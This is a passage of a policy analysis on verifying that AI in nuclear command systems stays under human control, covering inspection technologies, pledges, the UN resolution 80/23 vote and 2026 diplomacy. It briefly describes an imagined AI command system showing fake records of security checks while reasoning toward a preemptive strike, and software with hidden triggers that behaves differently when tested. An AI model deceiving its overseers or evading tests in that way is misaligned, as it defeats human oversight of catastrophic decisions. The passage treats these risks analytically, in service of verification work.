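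Russia, the United States and the IAEA designed such a device between 1996 and 2002 through the Trilateral Initiative. Shea, who ran the agency's office for the project, writes in *The Trilateral Initiative* that they first looked for an instrument that could measure freely without picking up anything classified, but found none. Shea adds that they also settled for having the agency confirm that a container held weapons-grade plutonium, without trying to establish that it came from a warhead.

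*Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) describes how the planned device works. The container goes into a shielded chamber, where detectors record its neutrons and gamma rays. A simple computer with no hard drive then checks whether plutonium is present, whether it has less than one part of plutonium-240 to ten parts of plutonium-239 (the mark of weapons-grade material), and whether its mass is above an agreed threshold. The inspector sees only "yes" or "no". If anyone opens the equipment during a secret measurement, a separate circuit cuts the power, which erases the readings.

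Inspectors can also run the device in an open mode, using unclassified plutonium, and see all the data. The security circuits are separate from the measuring equipment, so the equipment should work the same way in both modes.

American engineers demonstrated two prototypes, in 1999 and 2000. Both developed intermittent faults that appeared only in secure mode, when nobody could see the diagnostic information, and the engineers spent a lot of time looking for the causes. Langner and colleagues suggested giving the host private access to error codes, but then the inspector would need assurance that the host wasn't using this access to tamper with the device.

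The project's working group found no technical obstacle to inspections, but the Bush and Putin administrations lost interest, and the project ended in 2002 without an inspection agreement. Scientists demonstrated a later prototype in 2009. But Kütt and Glaser (2019) wrote in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* that no viable and widely accepted information barrier had yet emerged, because it had been too hard to show that the electronics contained no hidden switches.

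### Comparing two objects without recording either

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone confirm that a claim is true without learning anything else. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues built a physical version with no electronics in its detectors (*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, 2016). Each detector is a tube of gel full of tiny droplets. A fast neutron can turn a droplet into a visible bubble, so the number of bubbles shows how many neutrons passed through the object in front of the tube.

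Suppose, with invented figures, that neutrons passing through a genuine warhead make 300 bubbles in one detector, and that both sides have agreed on a total of 1,200. Before the inspection, the host makes 900 bubbles in that detector, out of the inspector's sight, so the genuine warhead brings the total to 1,200. Another detector, behind a denser part of the warhead, might start at 1,050 and gain 150. Every detector ends at about 1,200, as if no object had been there, so the inspector learns nothing about the design. A fake that let through more neutrons might bring the first detector to 1,350. The inspector would notice, because random variation at this level is only about 35 bubbles.

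The host could cheat by preparing the detectors to suit a fake, so the inspector decides at random which detectors go with which item. One item is a reference warhead the inspector already trusts, for instance because it came from an in-service missile the inspector chose. If nine of ten items are fakes, and a fake has a 10 per cent chance of passing with the wrong detectors, the host's chance of escaping detection is at most 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19 per cent. A second independent round would bring it below 4 per cent. A mismatch also leaves an uneven pattern that reveals part of the design, which gives the host another reason not to cheat.

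Philippe and colleagues tested the idea on an arrangement of aluminium and steel cubes, using seven detectors. An identical arrangement gave the flat result they expected, and three altered arrangements gave unmistakably different results. In a fourth, they replaced one steel cube with an aluminium one. Chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one they measured about 1.3 per cent of the time, so an inspector would want to repeat the test.

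Another design hides the object's properties behind a secret filter. Hecla and Danagoulian (2017) simulated it in *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena*. In *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, Engel and Danagoulian (2019) then showed by experiment that it could work. Inspectors could learn at most the combined mass and composition of the object and the filter, and putting one or two kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium in the filter would make that information useless.

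Sandia National Laboratories' *Overcoming the trust barrier in nuclear weapons verification measurements* explains that this secrecy makes it hard for the inspector to believe the result, because the host has to prepare the detectors and run the measurement.

Inspectors can verify warheads by comparison because they can find a genuine warhead to use as the reference. They have no such reference for command software, so they might confirm that two command posts run identical programs and still not know whether either program waits for human approval. Someone has to examine one copy first, and the host then has to show that the software in use matches that copy.

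### A fingerprint of the code

A cryptographic hash function turns any file into a short string of characters that serves as its fingerprint. Changing a single letter of the file produces a completely different string. A state could use the string to commit itself to a program without showing the program to anyone.

The state's engineers join a long random number to the code and compute the hash of the combination. The state publishes this hash, which is 64 characters long with a common modern function. Later, perhaps after retiring that version of the code, the state gives the code and the random number to an agreed examiner, such as a small group of technicians from a third country. The examiner computes the hash again, and a match shows that this is the same code the state's engineers originally hashed.

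The random number keeps a rival from guessing the program's contents. Suppose a rival has stolen the whole program except for one setting, which it knows is a number between 1 and 1,000. The rival would have to guess both the setting and a random number with about 77 digits, whereas without the random number it could compute 1,000 hashes and see which one matched the published string.

To cheat by preparing two programs with the same fingerprint, the state would need about 2<sup>128</sup> attempts, which would take some ten trillion years at a billion billion per second. This assumes that the hash function has no hidden flaw, and neither Washington nor Moscow fully trusts the other's standards. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) therefore joins an American hash to a Russian one, so that a cheat would have to defeat both. The combination protects secrecy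 less well than a single hash would, because a flaw in either function might reveal something about the data.

A matching fingerprint does not show that the deposited program is the one in use, or that it is the only one. The approved version could go unused while the command post ran another. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that the IAEA checks whether a state's declarations are both correct and complete. A fingerprint helps check correctness but not completeness.

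Perry's system, designed for warheads, has the same limit. Each warhead has a secret "passport" that records its location, status and every operation on it. Whenever an entry changes, the host sends the other state a fingerprint and a zero-knowledge proof that the change follows the treaty's rules, for instance that a rail journey took a permitted time. The entries come from the host's own inventory, which Perry argues states keep accurate because a mistake could mean losing track of a warhead. That incentive is much weaker for software, since a state could hide a second program without confusing its own staff.

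No similar proof is publicly known for the claim that a command program never acts without a person. Such a proof would have to cover everything the program might do with any input, as well as the equipment around it, while the warhead rules concern only a few fields in a table.

The examiner is a danger too, because anyone who reads the code may find its flaws. Perry's system allows the host to open only part of a deposit. The host computes a fingerprint for each part, then repeatedly combines the fingerprints in pairs until one covers the whole deposit. To prove that one part among 1,024 belongs to the deposit, the host reveals that part and ten other fingerprints. A state could use this to show only the module that passes orders to the launch equipment, but what that module does may depend on modules the examiner never sees.

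Opening a part can also reveal more than the host intended. In the warhead system, anyone who learns that two entries belong to the same warhead, and that nobody moved it in between, learns where it was before. With software, comparing two successive versions of a module shows what the engineers changed. If they were repairing a flaw, the comparison might show an attacker how to break into the software at a command post that had not yet received the repair.

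Even unopened fingerprints reveal how often the state updates its software. A sudden run of updates might mean that engineers had found a serious flaw or were preparing for a crisis. To hide this, the state could publish a new fingerprint, made with a fresh random number, on the first day of every month, whether or not the code had changed. The rival would then learn nothing from the timing, but an update on the second day would go undeclared for weeks.

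### Logs that nobody can quietly rewrite

A state could also keep a record of how people respond to its warning software. Each entry would give the time, the software's assessment, the officer's answer and a cryptographic fingerprint of the previous entry. If the state gives a rival the latest fingerprint every evening, it cannot later alter or delete an entry without creating a mismatch between the record and the fingerprints the rival holds. The rival sees only fingerprints until the two sides agree to open an entry.

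The chain cannot show that an entry was true when the system wrote it. A program might record "confirmed by duty officer" when no officer confirmed anything. Fujimoto and Benz imagine a worse case, in which an AI command system displays perfect records of security checks and allied confirmations while its reasoning does not use them and leads towards a preemptive strike. Nobody has seen a command system do this, but a state can produce a misleading log without a deceptive AI.

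One remedy is to record the officer's action at the switch, before the signal reaches any software that could alter it. *Field Trial of the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS)*, by Thomas, Hymel and colleagues, describes equipment that does something similar for nuclear material. It makes a secure copy of the data from a plant operator's own instruments and sends it to inspectors. The team tested it with Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate, at the Westinghouse fuel factory at Springfields in England. The trial did not involve launch decisions, and a copy taken at the switch would still not show why the officer turned it.

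Opened entries would reveal as much as exercise records. Even the number of entries is sensitive, because it shows how often the warning system reports something. The state could hide the number by adding blank entries to bring each day's log up to a fixed length.

Logs are only useful for checking how the software was used in exercises and false alarms, because nobody would be likely to check them if it helped to start a real nuclear war.

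### Chips that identify the program they run

Trusted hardware could help an inspector check that a state is running the program it deposited, using a method called remote attestation that many commercial computers support. A special chip takes a fingerprint of the software as the computer starts. The inspector sends a fresh random number so that the host can't replay an old answer, and the chip signs the number and the fingerprint with a secret key that should never leave it. The inspector then checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one on deposit.

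An inspector can use a software fingerprint to learn what a computer loaded without seeing the code. The fingerprint would also have to cover the settings and any numbers that a machine-learning system learned in training, because changing those can change the program's behaviour. The check covers only computers that the host has declared.

The computer belongs to the party the inspector trusts least, and that party can take it apart. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, in which someone with physical access to a server reads the traffic between its processor and its memory. They extracted secret signing keys from some fully updated machines with equipment costing less than $1,000, and a nuclear state could afford much better equipment. Anyone who has such a key can sign a false report.

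Two rivals would also have to agree on who makes the chip. Russia would be very unlikely to install an American one in a command post because it would probably fear a hidden kill switch, as Pakistan did with American locks. Requesting a signed report over a network would also create a new route into the system. To avoid this, an inspector could read the random number aloud for an operator to type in, then copy the answer from a screen. The inspector would still learn when the host had restarted or updated the machine.

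Much recent work on AI agreements relies on similar hardware, because an inspector walking through a data centre would find no physical trace of a forbidden computation. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) makes this point and describes chips that would enforce agreed rules and refuse forbidden operations. It estimates that developing and deploying these chips would take several years. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six layers of checks for large-scale AI instead of a single mechanism.

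These proposals are poorly suited to nuclear command. A chip that could refuse to work would alarm any government whose weapons must always respond to a legitimate order. Baker focuses on training runs that use thousands of specialised chips, and Fujimoto and Benz suggest monitoring how much computing power states use for military AI. But a warning program may need only a few ordinary processors, and changing what it is allowed to do takes almost no computing power.

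In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) are more hopeful about AI treaties. They accept that many ideal technical solutions are not yet feasible, but point out that physical inspection can often substitute for them. That may be true of data centres, but it doesn't help with command posts, where the purpose of the technology is to avoid physical inspection.

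### A gap between the AI and the launch equipment

A state could avoid most questions about code by keeping its analytical AI physically separate from the equipment that sends launch orders. The AI would receive sensor data and display its assessment on a screen. An officer would read it and, if an authorised leader ordered a launch, send the order on separate equipment with its own keys. Inspectors would look for a connection between the AI and the launch equipment, and the host could keep the software and data hidden.

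The AI may need information from the launch side, such as which missiles are ready. A one-way link can supply it. In the simplest kind, an optical fibre has a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so no signal can travel back. The transmitter must be on the launch side, because if it were on the AI's side, the link could carry a launch order. The Trilateral Initiative's information barrier used one-way connections for its switches and displays, so both American and Russian weapons scientists are familiar with the principle.

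This is the most promising of the methods for checking the narrow ban on automatic launch, because inspectors would not have to understand the AI. Its main weakness is that data could take a second route, such as a radio, a maintenance port or a removable drive. Technicians could also add a cable after the inspectors leave. An officer who copies the AI's recommendation without thinking would defeat the purpose of the gap, even if the equipment complied.

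Seals could help detect tampering between visits. Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems*, mention a fibre-optic seal that other engineers developed for warhead inspections. A seal on the cabinet where the two systems come closest might show that somebody had opened the cabinet, but not whether they did so for a repair or a violation. It also would not detect a connection between the systems elsewhere.

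The inspector would also learn how the room is wired. The host could reveal less by routing the relevant connections to a standard cabinet in a less sensitive room. The inspector would then have to trust that every connection went through the cabinet, or check by tracing the cables back to their source.

### Demonstrations in front of inspectors

The host could instead stage a false alarm. Operators would feed simulated sensor data into the system, the software would report an attack, and the officer would reject the report. The inspectors would see that no order left the room. The code and the real sensor data would stay hidden.

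An honest state could use such a demonstration to correct a rival's mistaken belief that its system is automatic. The demonstration would show that a person can refuse, but not that the system always waits for a person, because software can behave differently during a test. Volkswagen's diesel cars, for example, reduced their emissions when their software detected a test. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* compares this difficulty to that of detecting malicious software that stays inactive until it has left the test environment.

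Letting inspectors choose the scenarios would make the demonstration harder to rig, but random scenarios would be unlikely to activate a carefully hidden trigger. If automatic launch required one particular 32-bit code, a million random tests would have about a 1 in 4,300 chance of including it. Each test would also show inspectors what the system treats as an attack.

### Whose equipment to trust

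When inspectors use a measuring device at a nuclear site, the host needs to know that it is safe and does not record or transmit secrets, and the inspectors need to know that the host hasn't altered it. Specialists call the first check certification and the second authentication. The two conflict because a host who examines a device thoroughly has plenty of opportunity to change it.

Vavrek and colleagues describe how New START handled inspection equipment. Inspectors who supplied their own had to send it, or a copy, 30 days before the inspection. The host could spend eight hours partly dismantling it while an inspector watched, and between uses the host kept it in a building it controlled. The treaty allowed only simple neutron counters, and inspectors checked them mainly by confirming that they responded to a known radioactive source.

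More complex devices would need better checks, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Using Fuzz Testing to Detect Software Tampering* calls the existing ones outdated and easy for a determined opponent to defeat. Checking a fingerprint of the device's main program is not enough, as Vavrek and colleagues showed by altering a gamma-ray detector through a shared software library, which left the main program untouched. In their scenario, the host knows the hour of an inspection in advance. During that hour, the altered device counts 10 per cent too many gamma rays, so the host can remove and keep 10 per cent of a weapon's nuclear material.

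Their remedy is to run the device many times with random settings, including false clock times, before the host receives it and again after the host returns it. In a laboratory trial, this test detected the tampering in 38 of 100 repeated measurements and raised no alarms on an untouched device. It detected a different kind of tampering in 70 of 100, with one false alarm on the untouched device. The trial used an ordinary computer and a weak caesium source. It would have missed a trigger that responded only to plutonium, and Vavrek and colleagues say that authentication remains an open problem.

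This remedy would be awkward in a command post, because the inspector has to get the device back. A host would be reluctant to release a device that had been connected to its launch computers, since the device might contain copied data. If the host kept or destroyed it, the inspector could not repeat the test.

In June 2022, Norway, Sweden, Britain and the United States held an exercise on part of this problem at Y-12, a sensitive American nuclear weapons plant. The *2022 Data Authentication Demonstration* describes how they took inspectors' equipment into the plant to study how the host's checks affected the inspectors' confidence in the data. The four countries are on good terms, and the exercise did not involve a command system.

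Kütt and Glaser instead built a prototype information barrier with the 6502, a 1970s processor with only about 4,200 transistors. The processor's designers never expected anyone to use it for inspections, so they had little reason to hide a way to interfere with one. A chip this simple could compare two fingerprints and light a lamp, but could not analyse a modern warning program.

Both sides could also build several copies of a device together. The inspector would choose one at random for use and take some of the others apart. With ten copies, a host that had altered only one would have a 10 per cent chance of getting it into use. This method would suit a simple mechanical launch switch better than a computer, because dismantling the spares would reveal few of the host's secrets.

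No experiment on the public record has tried any of these methods on a working nuclear command system.

| Method | What people have tried | What exists only on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Information barrier | Prototypes demonstrated in 1999, 2000 and 2009 | A barrier that checks command software |
| Zero-knowledge comparison | Laboratory tests on stand-in objects | A test that shows what a command program can do |
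| Code fingerprint | Everyday use in computing; a prototype of Perry's warhead system, shown to the US State Department in 2023 | An exchange of command-software fingerprints between rivals |
| Decision log | Secure copying of instrument data at a fuel factory | A shared log of responses to nuclear warnings |
| Trusted hardware | Commercial chips, some of which researchers have broken | A chip that rival nuclear states both trust |
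| Physical gap | One-way links in the design of information barriers | Joint inspection of a launch chain |
| Staged demonstration | Inspection exercises with imaginary warheads | A demonstration at a command post |

A retired command post would be a sensible place for a first trial because its location and procedures would matter less and the host could remove the codes. Engineers from both sides could try to send a signal across a supposed gap, or to alter a sealed cabinet without leaving a trace. The host would still have to check how much of the old software and wiring its current system has inherited.

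## What governments have agreed about automation without inspection

Several governments have already promised that people will stay in control of nuclear weapons, although no method for checking command software is ready for use in a working command post. No outsider checks whether they keep these promises. The promises cover different things, so their exact wording matters.

### The pledges of 2022 and 2024

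In June 2022 Britain promised in a defence policy paper on AI to maintain "human political control of our nuclear weapons" at all times, however it used AI in its strategic systems. Weeks later Britain, France and the United States promised to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" their decisions on nuclear use. They made this promise in a joint paper to a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which recognises these three, Russia and China as nuclear-weapon states. In October the Pentagon promised in its Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" for such actions, whether the decision was to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

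These are statements of policy, which a later government could withdraw without breaking any law. The United States included the joint promise in a declaration on military AI that it proposed in February 2023, but removed it before other countries endorsed the final version that November.

According to the White House, Presidents Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. The two governments published separate accounts of the meeting and signed no joint document. The statement expresses a shared opinion but commits neither country to any particular step.

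The following month, Congress put a related principle into law. The defence authorisation act for 2025 makes it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use. The provision has legal force as a statement of policy, but it sets no penalty and gives nobody a new right to inspect. Congress did not pass a stricter 2023 bill that would have barred federal spending on systems that launch nuclear weapons without meaningful human control.

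The three Western allies promised more than Biden and Xi did. The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so it would allow a program to do all the analysis beforehand. The allies' promise also covers actions that inform the decision, which should include early warning. But it applies only to "critical" actions, and the three governments have not said publicly which actions are critical.

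American commanders clearly think the pledge allows many uses of AI. In March 2026 the head of STRATCOM said that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission and helped it interpret vast amounts of data, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). This is compatible with human control if people can still question the software's output, but outsiders cannot check whether they can.

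### What resolution 80/23 demanded

In October 2025 Mexico proposed a UN resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control. The General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved it by 115 votes to 8 with 44 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. On 1 December the full Assembly adopted it as resolution 80/23, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. The other 22 members did not vote.

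The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints the resolution's four operative paragraphs. In the first, the Assembly "demands" that states maintain human control and oversight over nuclear command, control and communications systems, with or without AI, until they have eliminated all nuclear weapons. In the second, it urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that systems containing AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons", and asks them to tell relevant forums, voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security", how they put this into practice. In the third, it calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures, and in the fourth, it puts the subject on its agenda for 2026.

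General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not legally binding, despite the word "demands". This one does not define human control or provide for verification. In UN documents, "nuclear-weapon States" usually means the five recognised by the NPT, so the request to publish policies probably does not cover India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan.

None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted in favour. The other three votes against came from Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025).

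| State | Vote on resolution 80/23 | Public position on who decides |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Against | Joint pledge of 2022, statement with China and law of 2024 |
| Britain | Against | National and joint pledges of 2022 |
| France | Against | Joint pledge of 2022 |
| Russia | Against | Published doctrine reserves the decision to the president |
| Israel | Against | Does not confirm that it has nuclear weapons |
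| North Korea | Against | A 2022 law puts the leader in command, but orders an automatic strike if an attack endangers the command system |
| China | Abstained | Statement with the United States in 2024 |
| India | Abstained | Told the UN in October 2026 that humans should take the decision |
| Pakistan | Abstained | A 2010 law sets out its National Command Authority |

### Reasons for the votes

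The resolution does not ask for inspections. A state could have voted for it and continued to withhold everything it withholds now, so nuclear states probably did not reject it to protect their secrets.

On 31 October 2025, France explained why it, the United Kingdom and the United States had not supported Mexico's UN draft, L.56. Their *Explanation of vote* (2025) objects that the draft does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI. The next sentence repeats the joint pledge of 2022 almost word for word. The Trump administration thus renewed a promise made under Biden, although it had not supported a similar demand from the UN.

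Japan has no nuclear weapons but abstained for much the same reason, so the objection about benefits was not merely an excuse for states with nuclear secrets. Japan wanted a better balance between the risks and opportunities of AI, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). It depends on American nuclear protection, which may have influenced its vote. Switzerland does not, and it voted in favour, but it still thought the text could have said more about how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war. It also complained that the text did not deal with what is special about human control of nuclear weapons. Egypt voted in favour too, but regretted that Mexico had given up much of the text's original ambition in an attempt to win over nuclear states, which "still elected to turn their back".

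Russia thought it premature for the General Assembly to take up the question before the nuclear states had discussed it among themselves, according to Mennesson and Harjani at RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. They describe China's reasoning as similar to that of the other nuclear states. Pakistan objected that the text ignored nuclear risks from AI outside command and control, and that it overlooked differences in how nuclear states manage their systems and what they disclose about them. Pakistan's second objection is the closest of these to an argument about secrecy, though it concerns differences between states rather than a refusal to disclose anything.

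Mennesson and Harjani suspect that the nuclear states wanted to prevent even a non-binding text from creating expectations about their behaviour. Another vote that day supports this for Britain and France, which neither voted against nor abstained on a more general resolution about military AI that passed by 167 votes to 5. They seem to have objected specifically to a UN demand about nuclear forces. In their joint explanation they also rejected several other resolutions on nuclear weapons. The United States and Russia opposed both AI texts. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* links the American votes to President Trump's aim of "global dominance" in AI.

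The stated reasons and the pattern of votes point more clearly to dislike of UN rules on nuclear policy and, for the United States, dislike of rules on AI than to secrecy, though secrecy may also have been a motive.

At the same session the Assembly voted 170 to 2, with 2 abstentions, to create a group of 21 experts to study how to verify nuclear disarmament. The United States voted against, citing the cost. The experts will meet between 2027 and 2029, and their suggested topics include warheads, nuclear material and delivery systems, but not command and control. Their work may therefore not help states check whether the promise in resolution 80/23 is being kept.

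### The diplomacy of 2026

In May, the 2026 NPT review conference became the third in a row to end without an agreed final document. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, notes that the conference failed even though the chair had reduced the draft to the treaty's most basic principles.

Officials from the five recognised nuclear states met in New York in the week of 5 October to discuss their nuclear doctrines. France, which chaired the group, had proposed an agenda in April that included "measures to reduce strategic risks", which could cover AI in command systems. None of the five has said publicly what they discussed or agreed, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026).

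The United States and China were also holding quiet talks about China's growing arsenal and an American allegation that China carried out a small nuclear test in 2020. CNN reported on 6 October that the two governments had discussed visits to each other's test sites, and that China had proposed visits to weapons laboratories. Three days later, senior Chinese officials denied proposing the laboratory visits. Such visits would not have shown inspectors anything about launch decisions.

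American and Chinese officials have also held separate talks on AI. The first round, in Geneva in May 2024, produced no agreement. Axios and Reuters reported that after Trump and Xi met in September 2026, Washington announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with another exchange due by November. A government that found a fault in its nuclear warning system could report it through such a channel, but only if it was willing to admit the fault.

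On 19 November, Presidents Xi, Trump and Putin met in Shenzhen and issued a short four-point declaration on UN reform, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear war. The fourth point repeats that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. The full text, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention AI, automation or human control. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026) adds that it contains no arms-control commitments and no date for the dialogue. Xi had agreed on human control with Biden two years earlier, so he could have agreed to a similar sentence with Trump, and it would have been the first to include Russia.

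AI in nuclear command was on the agenda of the UN's First Committee again. On 19 October India told the committee that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans" (News India Times, *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges*, 2026). India had earlier abstained on resolution 80/23, but evidently not because it rejected this principle. On 27 October the committee approved a broader disarmament resolution led by Japan by 150 votes to 7 (Jiji Press, *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution*, 2026). China and Russia voted against it, and the United States and France abstained.

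The 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons began their first review conference in late November. On 4 December they called on all nuclear-armed countries to keep their weapons under human control, and warned that AI in command and early-warning systems could increase the danger. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations* (2026). By the end of 2026, governments on both sides of the disarmament debate had endorsed human control, but the nuclear-armed states had not jointly committed to it.

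### What keeps a promise that nobody inspects

States have kept some uninspected promises about weapons and broken others. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned a class of weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union joined it but secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in the world, which Russia's president acknowledged in 1992. In autumn 1991, President George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev each promised to withdraw thousands of short-range nuclear weapons, also without inspections. Both countries carried out most of the withdrawals, although American officials later doubted that Russia had completed its share.

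Bush and Gorbachev each had their own reasons to keep the promises they made in 1991. The Soviet Union was breaking up, and both feared that someone might steal or misuse its scattered weapons. By contrast, the Soviet biologists' superiors expected a military advantage from cheating and saw little chance of being caught.

A promise of human control looks more like the 1991 promise, because most governments would keep a person in charge even if nobody had asked them to. A leader who hands the launch decision to a machine gives up personal power over the country's most important weapons. The machine might also start a war by mistake, or an enemy might trick it into starting one.

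This reason weakens when leaders expect an attack meant to kill them. Suppose, using invented figures, that a government counts an accidental nuclear war as a loss of 100 and guaranteed retaliation after its leaders' deaths as a gain of 10. If an automatic launch system would start a war by mistake once in 1,000 years, its expected loss is 0.1 per year. If the government sees a 1 in 1,000 chance that an attack in the coming year would prevent it from retaliating, the system's expected gain is only 0.01. The government therefore has no reason to automate unless it comes to see such an attack as much more likely.

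Now suppose that in a crisis the government sees a 5 per cent chance of such an attack within a week. Switching the system on for that week has an expected benefit of 0.5. The expected harm is less than 0.002, or about 0.1 if the tension makes a mistake 50 times as likely. Even then, the expected benefit is about five times the expected harm, so automation seems worthwhile. A government that made its pledge sincerely could still break it that week.

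The government would have less reason to break its promise if it were more certain of being able to retaliate. Using the same figures, if submarines and deputy leaders allowed it to retaliate after 99 of every 100 such attacks, the benefit of automation would fall from 0.5 to 0.005, far too small to outweigh the drawbacks. A rival that wants the other country to keep human control therefore has an interest in that country's command system being hard to destroy. Acting on that interest is difficult, since the same rival may be planning to attack the system in a war.

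North Korea's nuclear forces law of September 2022 reflects this fear. It provides that, if an attack endangers the command system, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately". This need not mean that a computer decides, since the law also refers to a plan settled in advance, which officers could carry out. That would be close to predelegation, which most pledges so far allow because a human still gives the order. A government that feared decapitation could therefore keep its pledge on automation and still greatly increase the risk of an unintended launch.

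A rival learns little when a state makes such a pledge, because a state planning to cheat would make it just as readily. The pledge may have more effect at home, where an engineer or officer ordered to remove the human step can point to a published policy, and an American official can also point to a statute. Legislators can ask whether a new contract is consistent with the pledge. Unlike foreign governments, these people already have some access to the system. They would probably achieve least in countries where one leader controls the army, the courts and the press.

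### Agreeing on what human control means

The simplest step would be for governments to explain what they are promising. In *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) find wide support for human control but no shared definition of it. Some governments may mean a person is "in the loop", which usually means the system waits for approval. Others may mean a person is "on the loop", watching a system that acts unless somebody stops it. This difference could determine whether a nuclear weapon is launched.

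Su and colleagues write that in Chinese usage, "nuclear command, control and communications" (NC3) refers mainly to software and applications, while the American definition also includes the infrastructure for warning, planning and directing forces. A Chinese and an American official could therefore agree to keep NC3 under human control but have different equipment in mind.

Experts outside government can do some of this work. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security since 2019, and participants have produced a joint glossary of AI terms. A glossary reveals no secrets, and diplomats can use it without first agreeing on policy. Su and colleagues suggest that nuclear states go further and identify which features of AI systems they find destabilising.

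Governments find it harder to agree on a definition of human control as it becomes more exact. If the definition required at least ten minutes for deliberation, a state whose leader has six would have to admit that it falls short, change its posture or refuse to sign. Rivals might infer from a refusal how quickly the state expects to launch. Governments may have left the term "human control" vague partly for this reason, though no public evidence shows that they did so deliberately.

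### Publishing policies and testing standards

A government could also publish how it tests AI before using it in a command system. Perry World House argues that this is easier for AI than for most military technology because AI has commercial origins, and many of its standards and testing practices are already partly public. An agreement could refer to them without exposing a secret programme. Su and colleagues similarly recommend principles on accountability, safety and reliability testing, backed by technical standards.

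The United States has already released a nuclear testing rule, in STRATCOM's 2020 instruction, without releasing the test results. A standard for warning software might require a minimum number of simulated attacks and false alarms, testing by people who did not build the software, and retesting after every major change. It could omit the simulations themselves, which could help an attacker design a deception.

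Civilian standards may not transfer well, however, because developers have little data on nuclear crises, as Mennesson and Harjani point out. A rival could also read the standard without knowing whether the system had passed it, or whether commanders in a hurry had waived the test.

Perry World House argues that armed forces adopt AI slowly, so an agreement reached now could stay relevant for years, despite critics' frequent objection that AI changes too fast for agreements. The argument is convincing for testing standards, which apply while engineers are developing and installing a system. But slow adoption does little to protect against a government that changes an installed system's permissions during a crisis.

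### Hotlines and launch notifications

An incident hotline addresses a different risk, that a fault in one country may look like hostile preparation in another. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on something similar in 1971. Each promised to notify the other immediately if its warning system detected unidentified objects or showed signs of interference, in circumstances that could lead to nuclear war. Each also promised to maintain its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, as it thought necessary. The agreement has no inspections and no end date.

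Since the late 1980s the two countries have exchanged notifications through nuclear risk reduction centres staffed around the clock. On 11 September 2001 the United States used its centre to reassure the Kremlin that American forces were not going on alert against Russia, according to *From declaration to feasibility* (2026), an analysis by the European research institute ECFR. ECFR suggests that China should set up its own centre. The Institute for Security and Technology, a research group in California, has proposed CATALINK, a simple, sturdy system that leaders of several nuclear-armed states could use to communicate if ordinary networks failed.

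A hotline helps only if the other side answers, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. China has also used talks as leverage. It held arms control consultations with the United States in November 2023 and later suspended them over American arms sales to Taiwan.

A state might also have reasons not to report an AI incident. If it found an intruder in its command network, calling the suspected culprit would reveal that it had found the intrusion, and perhaps how. If its warning software had failed, a rival would learn from the call that its defences were temporarily weak. The 1971 promise covers only events that could lead to nuclear war, when a government may decide that staying silent is more dangerous than admitting the problem. A new agreement on AI incidents should probably start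 with the same narrow group of events.

Launch notifications avoid much of this difficulty because they concern something rivals will see anyway. Governments tell each other in advance about missile tests and space launches, so warning crews can expect them and their software can take them into account. Russia has notification agreements with both the United States and China. The United States and China have no such agreement with each other, but China voluntarily notified Washington and others before its missile tests over the Pacific in 2024 and 2026. ECFR considers an agreement among all three countries one of the more feasible next steps. Britain and France already give notice through a voluntary international code.

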